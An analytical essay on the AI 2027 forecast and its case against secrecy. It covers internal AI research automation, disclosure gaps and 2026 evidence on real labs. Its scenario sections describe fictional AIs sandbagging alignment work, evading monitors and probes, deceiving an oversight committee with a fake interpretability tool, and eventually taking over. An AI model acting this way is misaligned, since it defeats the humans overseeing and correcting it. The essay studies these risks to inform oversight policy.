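# The secret internal intelligence explosion in AI 2027 and the AI Futures Project's case against secrecy

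## How OpenBrain automates its own research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 onward as it hands more and more of its research to its AI systems, which help build better ones. The public sees only part of this until October 2027, when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the New York Times. The story then splits into two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down.

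The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a similar forecast in August 2021, a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". More than a year before ChatGPT came out, it predicted AI systems that reason step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Scott Alexander, a blogger who later joined the project, lists three misses in *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had put the chip controls in mid-2024 and AI victory at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came earlier, in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that never happened.

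In the post, Kokotajlo promised a sequel covering 2027 and beyond. OpenAI hired him about a year later, which limited what he could say in public, and the sequel didn't appear. He broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. His co-authors were Alexander, the competitive forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who handled the forecasts of computing power and security. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland dates the first draft to early 2024 and gives Alexander much of the credit for making the final draft readable.

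The AI Futures Project wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until it reached an ending. It then threw out that draft and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from over 100 people informed the result. In the version of the game described on the project's website, play starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that outperforms its best programmers. The game is a reasonable way to find out how officials and executives might behave once such a system exists, but it isn't evidence of whether or when one will exist, because it assumes one already does.

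The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, but it was not their median, the date by which a forecaster thinks the odds are even. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put most of the probability on the decades after it. Kokotajlo's own median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the scenario was being written, and other members of the team had later dates. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to get the overall shape right and accepted that most of the details would be wrong. The team also thought progress within 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they described. By mid-2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) put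 the real pace at about 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

### What the multiplier measures

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. OpenBrain sets out to start one through internal deployment, which means using an AI system for its own work, whether or not anyone outside the company gets access.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) tracks the explosion with one number, the AI R&D progress multiplier. It compares how fast a company makes progress when it uses its AIs to speed up research with how fast the same company would progress without them. If the company achieves in one week with AIs what would take five weeks without them, the multiplier is 5. The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

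The multiplier counts only better algorithms. AI also improves because companies buy more chips, and AI 2027 attributes about half of normal progress to each. Automating research doesn't make chips arrive any faster in this part of the story. If algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of m and progress from chips continues at its normal rate, overall progress speeds up by (m + 1)/2. A multiplier of 10 therefore gives 5.5, which AI 2027 rounds to about 5.

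The multiplier is also relative to the progress unaided humans would make at the same point, so a high multiplier doesn't mean that progress stays fast forever. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a given model every year and run out of improvements after five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, the cost halves every 3.65 days and the improvements run out in 18 to 37 days.

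### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

OpenBrain's first research-focused system, Agent-1, is good at many things, especially AI research. The company has trained it for that purpose on its own large body of code, and code is easy to train on because a computer can check whether a program works. By early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, meaning that OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. Agent-1 knows practically every programming language but struggles with long tasks, and AI 2027 compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management.

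Agent-2 follows in January 2027 with a multiplier of 3. OpenBrain keeps training it, updating it every day on data that the previous day's version generated. Agent-2 designs and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts. It is weaker at what AI 2027 calls research taste, which means choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right lessons from them. Its research taste matches that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff. Every human researcher now manages a team of AIs.

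In March 2027 thousands of Agent-2 copies help OpenBrain to two breakthroughs, and the system that incorporates them is Agent-3.

The first changes how the AI reasons. A language model of the 2025 kind works through a hard problem by writing notes to itself, one word or word fragment at a time, and reading them back. Each fragment carries about 17 bits of information. Inside the network, the model's working state is a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Agent-3 feeds those vectors straight back into itself instead of converting them into words, which could carry over 1,000 times more information per step. AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". Humans can't read it. Researchers used to get a good idea of what a model was doing from its written notes. Now they must either ask Agent-3 to summarise its own reasoning or try to interpret the vectors with limited tools, so a developer worried that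 the system is hiding something has to rely partly on the system's own account.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project knew of no leading company that had put neuralese into its best models. Training with it is inefficient because the model can no longer learn from many words of a text in parallel. AI 2027 guesses that the trade-off will look better by April 2027. It also acknowledges that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly honest English, misaligned goals will be much easier to spot and the story becomes "importantly different and more optimistic".

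The second breakthrough is iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means using much more computing power to get better answers from an existing model, for instance by letting it think for longer or running many copies and keeping only the best results. Distillation means training a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, with less computing power. OpenBrain then amplifies the new model and repeats the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman at Go this way. The method had long worked where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and coding. In the scenario, models can now judge quality well enough to extend it to vaguer work.

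Agent-3 is a superhuman coder that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but faster and more cheaply. The multiplier rises only to 4 at first. By June it reaches 10, with 250,000 copies writing and testing code around the clock, and most of OpenBrain's human staff can no longer contribute anything useful. Removing the best human researchers would still slow research by half, but when they propose an idea, the AIs often reply with a report showing that they tested it three weeks ago and it didn't work.

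Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy running at human speed is already better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 of them at about 50 times human thinking speed. This makes algorithmic progress about 50 times faster, so the company makes roughly a year of progress every week. Agent-3 has the job of monitoring Agent-4, whose internal vectors are now as unreadable to Agent-3 as Agent-3's are to humans.

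### Why 200,000 coders give only a fourfold speedup

When Agent-3 first appears, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies. Several copies work together as one coder, and AI 2027 (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the total equals 50,000 of the world's best coders, each working at 30 times human speed. The resulting fourfold speedup in algorithmic progress looks small for such a workforce. A footnote calls it an "uncertain best guess" and notes that it amounts to only about a doubling of overall progress.

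This is mostly because writing code is only one part of AI research. Researchers also have to decide what to test, run the experiments on a large number of chips, and work out what the results mean. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that superhuman coders would speed up coding by about 100 times. But the experiments would take just as long to run, and the number of chips is limited, so past a certain point adding more coders would only lengthen the wait for chips.

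The coders can still help the company use its hardware better. They can catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, or redesign it to need fewer chips. They also write code fast enough for the company to put all its chips on the most important project for a while. With human coders, the chips would sit idle for days between programs. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a rough range for each of these gains, multiply them to get 5.8, and lower that to 5. The scenario uses 4. They say the real number could be substantially higher or lower, and it's hard to see how anyone could have done much better than guess.

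Research taste is the way past this bottleneck. A researcher who picks experiments that are twice as informative gets twice as much from the same chips. Agent-3 lags in taste because the feedback needed to train it takes much longer to arrive than feedback on code, and there is less data. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best person rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, with about 3.25 of that coming from taste. Eight people is a very small sample, and much of the later forecast depends on their answers.

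AI 2027 divides the remaining progress into milestones. It estimates how long humans alone would take to get from each milestone to the next without extra chips, then shortens that time according to the multiplier.

| Milestone | Date in the race ending | Multiplier in *Takeoff Forecast* | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone (median) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | about 4 years |
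| Superhuman AI researcher (matches the best human on all research tasks, but faster and cheaper) | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human researcher) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence (much better than the best human at every cognitive task) | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

Four years of human work at five times the speed would take almost ten months. But the multiplier climbs towards 25 during that work, so the simulated median is under four months. The multiplier also rises during each later step, so over a century of human research fits into nine months. These estimates are highly uncertain. Given a superhuman coder in March 2027, the forecast's 80 percent range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

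Better AIs do more research, but discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on which effect is stronger. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure this with r, the number of times the value of the AIs' research labour doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement comes faster than the last. Their median estimate is about 4. Tom Davidson, whose economic model of AI takeoff they build on, estimated 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that r is probably near or below 1 once the need for chips and data is included, in which case the acceleration would die out. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the usual estimates measure how much less compute new methods need to match old results, and so miss abilities that the old methods could never have reached with any amount of compute. That seems right,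 but it doesn't show how much higher r should be, and the gap between 1.2 and 4 is mostly a difference in intuition.

The forecast for the period before March 2027 has a separate weakness. It relies on a trend from METR, an organisation that measures the length of coding tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings keep getting shorter, by March 2027 AIs could handle tasks that take humans years. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast depends heavily on intuitions about how strongly the trend will accelerate, and that he considers this unavoidable for now. He also described a mistake in the original timelines model, which assumed that AIs that double researchers' productivity also double the rate of progress. This ignored the fact that discoveries get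 harder to find. Correcting the mistake was a large part of why the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original model had. The mistake affected the forecast for the period before the superhuman coder. The takeoff calculation doesn't have this problem because it compares humans and AIs at the same stage of difficulty.

### Why OpenBrain keeps its best systems for itself

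OpenBrain mostly keeps Agent-2 and Agent-3 for its own research, though it could make a great deal of money by selling access to them. Using its chips for research helps build systems that speed up research further, a compounding gain that it wouldn't get from serving customers. OpenBrain is racing its American competitors and China, and believes that whoever automates research first will keep widening its lead.

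The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* estimates how a leading company divides its computing power. The share used to serve outside customers falls from 33 percent in 2024 to 13 percent by the end of 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 4 percent to 35 percent. The amount of computing power serving customers still doesn't fall, because the company's total stock of chips grows so quickly. Running the AI researchers takes only about 6 percent, since additional researchers would have no computing power for their experiments. *Compute Forecast* describes these shares as a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

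Products still matter, but they only need to beat what competitors are selling. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 once rival public models have matched its predecessor, and a cheaper version, Agent-1-mini, in late 2026, just as others seem to be catching up again. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal, citing its dangers, and AI 2027 puts "responsibly" in quotation marks when describing the decision. AI 2027 also gives more ordinary reasons: further training is still improving the model, and companies often take a few months to release a product based on an internal result. In July 2027, when trailing companies release systems approaching the one OpenBrain had in January, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but ten times cheaper to run, so that serving the public doesn't take chips away from research.

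This only works for a company with a comfortable lead. AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. Lifland traces that choice to early 2024, when OpenAI seemed to be ahead. He said on the AXRP podcast that he now thinks a close race is more likely, and that close competition would probably shrink the gap between what a company has internally and what the public can see.

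## Who knows what, before and after the leaked memo

In January 2027, the only people who know what OpenBrain's Agent-2 can really do are 200 people at the company, 50 American officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years. The AI Futures Project calls this group an elite silo.

Of the 200, 140 work on making the models more capable, 25 handle security and monitoring, 15 deal with dangerous capabilities, 10 are executives, and 10 work on alignment, the attempt to give a system the goals its developers intend. Of the officials, 15 come from the White House, 10 each from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, and 5 from the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. OpenBrain had roughly 3,000 employees a year earlier, so most of its staff are presumably outside the silo. Nobody inside it represents Congress,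 the courts or an allied government.

| Group | January to April 2027 | May to July | August and September | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff in the silo | Know what Agent-2 and then Agent-3 can do | Watch Agent-3 overtake most of them | Barely follow Agent-4; some find warning signs | Argue their case to the Oversight Committee |
| President and advisers | Hear about Agent-2 in February | Have seen an early Agent-3 and expect AGI soon | Realise that AIs now dominate AI research | Join in managing OpenBrain |
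| Rest of the government | A few dozen officials know about Agent-2 | News spreads slowly; most underestimate the pace | Defence officials and diplomats plan for superintelligence | Some officials receive subpoenas |
| Congress | Outside the silo | Sees what the public sees | Sees what the public sees | Learns about Agent-4 from the press |
| Allies | Outside the silo | Britain and the EU remain in the dark | Closest intelligence partners get limited access to Agent-3 | Discover that they had seen only obsolete models |
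| China | Has spies in place; steals Agent-2 in February | One spy still passes on research secrets | Loses the spy, but already knows the plans for Agent-4 | Joins calls for a pause |
| Rival American companies | Trail by three to nine months | Release systems close to OpenBrain's from January | See Agent-3-mini but not Agent-4 | Learn about Agent-4 from the press |
| The public | Uses Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini | Hears that AGI has arrived; gets Agent-3-mini | Uses Agent-3-mini | Hears about Agent-4 for the first time |

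### Why the White House takes until August

OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Safety Institute in February, mostly to protect itself. The executive branch is about the only body that could stop the company, and it might find out anyway and be displeased. A friendly White House can also cut red tape, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors. Congress and the courts are less of a threat because they are too slow, divided or deferential to the President, and "too out of the loop". That last reason is circular, since not knowing keeps Congress from acting, which gives OpenBrain little reason to inform it.

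The officials care most about hacking. Agent-2 is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities. The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and adds security requirements to its defence contract instead. China then steals Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, and the theft strengthens the sense of an arms race. By May the President and his advisers agree that AGI is probably close, but disagree about what would follow.

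The White House first grasps in August that an intelligence explosion is under way. Officials could think of AI as the equivalent of good personal assistants when it was doubling or tripling the speed of research, but by August it is multiplying that speed by 25.

About six months pass between the first briefing and real understanding, and secrecy explains only part of the delay. The AI Futures Project says most people underestimate the pace of AI progress because few have access to OpenBrain's newest systems and because the truth sounds like science fiction. More openness would fix the access problem but might do little to make the truth more believable.

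Even in August, the President relies heavily on what OpenBrain tells him. He asks whether the AIs are on America's side, and the company assures him that they are fully obedient. A small group of officials draws up plans in case an AI goes rogue, though most of the government considers that unlikely.

### How OpenBrain keeps everyone else out

OpenBrain says it is holding back Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, and the danger is real. Its safety team has found that Agent-2, if it escaped and wanted to survive, might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. Researchers had also warned for years that a company could automate AI research internally and leave humans unable to keep up, but OpenBrain cites this same ability as a reason not to inform the public. The danger is a good reason to restrict who can use the model, but it's much less clear why it would be a reason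 to stop Congress from finding out what the model can do.

OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but the agreement counts only release outside the company as deployment. OpenBrain can use Agent-2 and Agent-3 internally for months without showing the UK anything or breaking its promise. The European Union is also behind, because OpenBrain hasn't deployed its best models there. Safeguards that start at release don't help much when the company plans to use its best systems internally first.

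In May, the defence contract requires everyone working on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get one quickly. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views and people who sympathise with AI safety, the last group for fear that they might blow the whistle. Because so much of the work is automated, losing them does the company little harm.

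OpenBrain keeps its secrets badly. One spy for China stays in place until August, when wiretaps on the company's employees expose the leak. By then China has the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4, so for most of the year it knows far more about OpenBrain than Congress does. An insider still goes to the press in October. Meanwhile, the company has pushed out some of the people most likely to notice problems with Agent-4.

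### What the public learns in July, and what it misses

In July, rival companies call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but the President's support protects it. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI and releasing Agent-3-mini.

External evaluators get the model only a week before its release. They find that, with further training, it could give amateurs frighteningly effective help with biological weapons. OpenBrain releases it anyway, keeping it on the company's own servers, where its safeguards are very hard to get around. That distinction is sensible, but it makes danger look like a weaker explanation for the earlier decision to keep Agent-2 private. OpenBrain made that decision when it had a comfortable lead, and released a dangerous model once its competitors started to catch up.

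The public learns from the announcement that Agent-3-mini is better than the typical OpenBrain employee, and Silicon Valley concludes that superintelligence is near. But outsiders can judge the frontier only by this product, which is weaker than Agent-3. Sceptics point to things Agent-3-mini can't do and can't check whether Agent-3 can do them.

Agent-3 exists in March, and the public gets its mini version in July. If the multiplier stays at 4 from March to May and at 10 throughout June, that four-month delay hides 3 × 4 + 10 = 22 months of ordinary algorithmic progress by unaided humans. In September the multiplier is 50, so one month contains 50 months of ordinary progress, or just over four years.

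This matters for the disclosure gap, the time between a capability first existing inside a company and the public learning of it. The public hears about Agent-4 roughly a month after it appears, much sooner than it heard about Agent-3. But the company makes more than twice as much algorithmic progress in that month as in the four months in spring. At Agent-4's pace, a rule giving companies three months to report a new system would allow more than 12 years of ordinary algorithmic progress before the deadline.

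These figures are rough because a real multiplier would rise gradually, and they leave out progress from additional chips. With those chips included, the four months in spring contain about 13 months of ordinary overall progress, and the month at a multiplier of 50 contains about 25. The gap in September is still much larger.

### The evidence against Agent-4

By September even the people in the silo can barely follow the research. Their relationship to their AIs is roughly that of OpenBrain's board of directors to the company.

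Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. Only a small part aimed at honesty, and outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training couldn't distinguish honest answers from answers that merely looked honest. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of following OpenBrain's rules.

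Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, notices that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a system worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been putting effort into doing those tasks badly and that the noise disrupted it. But AI systems have many unexplained quirks, such as some prompts giving better results than others for no obvious reason, and this could be another.

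Another warning sign comes from probes, which are detectors trained to recognise particular kinds of thinking from a network's internal activity. OpenBrain's probes suggest that Agent-4 thinks about deception and AI takeover a lot, sometimes during unrelated work. But probes produce false alarms, and Agent-4 has legitimate reasons to think about these subjects because it does alignment research.

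The alignment team also has some evidence from other models that it deliberately built to be misaligned. These models stayed misaligned through training, and the team's methods didn't reliably catch them. This shows that OpenBrain could easily miss a scheming Agent-4, but not that Agent-4 is scheming.

Each finding has an innocent explanation, but together they are worrying enough for the researchers to circulate an internal memo. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have Agent-3 design a more transparent system, even if it is less capable. Less worried colleagues reply that Agent-4 can't do much harm while Agent-3 watches it inside secure data centres. But Agent-4 is much smarter than its monitors and already runs the company's cybersecurity.

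OpenBrain's leaders are interested in the proposal but reluctant to risk losing their lead because of circumstantial evidence. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind.

In a footnote, the AI Futures Project says it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch such scheming. The rest of the story therefore depends on a lucky discovery and someone willing to leak it.

### The leak and the Oversight Committee

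In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times, which runs the headline "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns". The article describes the signs of misalignment, evaluations of Agent-4's abilities in persuasion and bioweapons, and its capacity to automate most white-collar jobs.

The public already distrusts AI, and the article causes a huge backlash. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage it. One in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. Congress sends subpoenas to administration officials, OpenBrain executives and members of the alignment team. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say stopping AI is their top priority.

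America's allies are furious. In August the White House gave its Five Eyes intelligence partners, including Britain, limited access to Agent-3, and they now realise that it was already obsolete. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause. India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

The White House worries about misalignment, job losses, and how much power a single private company has acquired. It considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO but backs off after employees protest. Instead it expands the existing defence contract to create an Oversight Committee of government representatives and company leaders. It then tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but now has proper oversight. Amending the contract is a quick way to give the government a role in oversight, but it gives Congress no role in choosing the committee's members.

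The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that OpenBrain now depends on a system that may be working against it, and that years of progress are happening in weeks. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes more safety training and better monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

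### Two endings from the same vote

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's quick fixes remove the warning signs without solving the problem. Agent-4 becomes more careful and builds Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4.

From November onward, Agent-5 deceives even the Oversight Committee. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop the project and ensures that none appears. It builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which passes every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans support negotiations, but OpenBrain persuades the President to continue.

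In 2028 the public gets access to Agent-5, the most advanced American system, but no human knows what it is trying to do. China's AI understands its goals and makes a deal with it, and in 2030 their joint successor wipes out humanity.

In the slowdown ending, public pressure and their own fears lead the members to vote 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory that lets Agent-4's copies coordinate, so they have to message each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier work. The copies can't agree on a cover story, so they contradict each other, and OpenBrain finally has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

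OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in English that humans can read. Safer-1 speeds up research much less, with a multiplier of 20 against 70 for Agent-4 by that point. To protect America's lead, the President merges five rival projects into OpenBrain using the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence. The committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. Members can read each other's conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for any of them to plot against the others.

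The public still isn't told everything. In May 2028 the President announces superhuman AI, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version that has secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. When voters ask the Vice President during that year's election campaign who controls the AIs, he mentions a group of experts but gives no details. His opponent wants Congress to have control, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow.

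### What the leak changed

The leak forces OpenBrain's leaders to make a decision they had been avoiding, and it involves more of the government in making it. In the slowdown ending, it also brings in outside researchers, who probably do more than anyone else to prevent disaster. OpenBrain could have invited them in January, when it had more time and its systems were much less capable.

But the leak doesn't determine what happens next, since the evidence and the public anger are the same in both endings. Congress can send subpoenas and voters can protest, but only the committee's ten members vote on Agent-4. They vote 6–4 to continue in one ending and, with two votes changed, 6–4 to slow down in the other.

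In the slowdown ending, the committee gives both major parties equal access to its AI during the 2028 election, partly because some members have principles and partly because another insider might blow the whistle. The AI Futures Project thinks the committee must eventually either give up its power or subvert democracy to keep it, and considers both plausible. The first, better outcome could happen if, for example, a member learns of a plot and tells Congress or the press.

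A closer race might leave less room for any of this. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's alternative version of the story, puts two American rivals only one month behind OpenBrain. The committee in AI 2027 already finds it hard to slow down with a two-month lead over China. If OpenBrain also had strong domestic rivals, stopping its system would do much less to slow the overall race.

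The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend either ending. It prefers the decision to slow down, but it rejects many of the choices in both branches and says the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo called that ending a "terrifying path" and said it wasn't one to aim for.

The group published its proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander calls it a wish list rather than another prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

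## Whether such an explosion could stay hidden

OpenBrain keeps its secret until October 2027 because the public hears about new systems months late, few people need to know about them, no rival is close behind, and outsiders can't measure how fast its research is going. In April 2025 these four conditions were mostly guesses. AI companies now delegate much of their research to their own systems, so there is some evidence on each point.

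### How late the public finds out

Kokotajlo guessed in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the public typically hears about a frontier capability 3 to 9 months after it first exists, but he didn't list the cases behind this estimate. He expected companies to lengthen the gap as they approached AGI, even while using the undisclosed system to build more powerful ones.

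Companies have since been eager to show some of what their unreleased models can do. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported that an internal model found the argument ("Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?", December 2026). Famous results impress customers, recruits and investors, which gives a company a reason not to keep its best models secret. But the company chooses which results to publicise, and outsiders can learn little from a proof about how much the model speeds up the company's own research.

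Claude Mythos Preview is a closer parallel to Agent-2. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2, and only the silo learns what it can do. Anthropic also withheld Mythos Preview from general release, but announced the model in April 2026, and a foreign government's testers had access to it. That month Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small simulated company network built by the UK AI Security Institute, according to the institute's "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026). So a company can withhold a dangerous model without hiding it, though the announcement date doesn't show how long Anthropic had already been using the model.

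Bad news seems to come out more slowly. Information Age reported in "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and that the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, three months later. This was an incident rather than a new capability, so it isn't strictly an example of the disclosure gap.

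The best measurement of the gap so far probably comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic's models as of July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published this view on November 5, nearly four months later, after Anthropic had given it private data. That delay is near the bottom of Kokotajlo's range, and Anthropic had agreed to an outside review.

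### How many people need to know

Kokotajlo's second reason for expecting secrecy is that automated research needs fewer humans, so fewer people could leak. He compares a future AGI project with Google's Dragonfly, a project to build a censored search engine for China, and Maven, a project to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Both became public in 2018 after employees objected. An AGI project could involve fewer people than these did, and he also expects companies to keep their teams more isolated from one another.

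By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Several internal teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with problems because agents now handled most of them.

But the number of people who know hasn't shrunk much yet. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when METR studied Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of the most useful dates for each unreleased model was the day most employees got access to it. OpenBrain's silo, by contrast, excludes most of the company. Anthropic's practice makes more sense while humans still do much of the research, since a model can't help researchers who aren't allowed to use it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the company's speedup.

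A very small silo becomes practical only when AIs can do nearly everything. METR found that AIs couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". So nobody has really tested this assumption.

Kokotajlo also said he could be wrong if AGI had to learn continuously from millions of customer interactions, because that training would be hard to conceal. He didn't expect this to be necessary if AGI arrived within a few years, but added that he would be glad to be wrong. In AI 2027, Agent-2 generates training data itself, without customer interactions.

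### What a close race would change

One objection to OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months is that several companies use similar methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so one of them is unlikely to have an intelligence explosion alone. Steven Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a January 2026 scenario, explores this possibility with two close American rivals. Competitors only a month behind would have to keep releasing strong products to win customers, and each release would show the public fairly recent frontier capabilities.

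This is a good objection to the idea of an isolated explosion but a weaker one to a secret explosion, since three companies could each automate their research in private and release only what competition forced them to. At Agent-4's pace, even a month-old product could be a poor guide to what the company has now.

By autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing figures on how much of their research AI does, so at least two companies were automating research at the same time. That makes OpenBrain's isolation in AI 2027 look less realistic. But competition also gives companies a reason to hide evidence of how they are speeding up, and Anthropic cited this reason when it redacted METR's findings.

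### What METR found, and what Anthropic redacted

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

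Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and that other factors contributed more when it began in late 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

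The main public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses give a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

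The benchmark data alone are therefore consistent with quite a small acceleration. METR had other evidence, but it discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, and the quotation doesn't mean that Anthropic redacted most of the report. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

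Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them on commercial grounds and said competitors could use the missing details to speed up their own research. That's plausible for details of methods, but it is harder to judge whether Anthropic needed to remove so much, because checking would require seeing what it removed.

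Even the public evidence of acceleration depends on private data. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, so outsiders who carefully followed every launch could still have missed the acceleration.

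Some very well-informed outsiders underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that METR's estimates imply AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which they calculate is five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model, using Kokotajlo's assumptions, had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speedup by November 2026.

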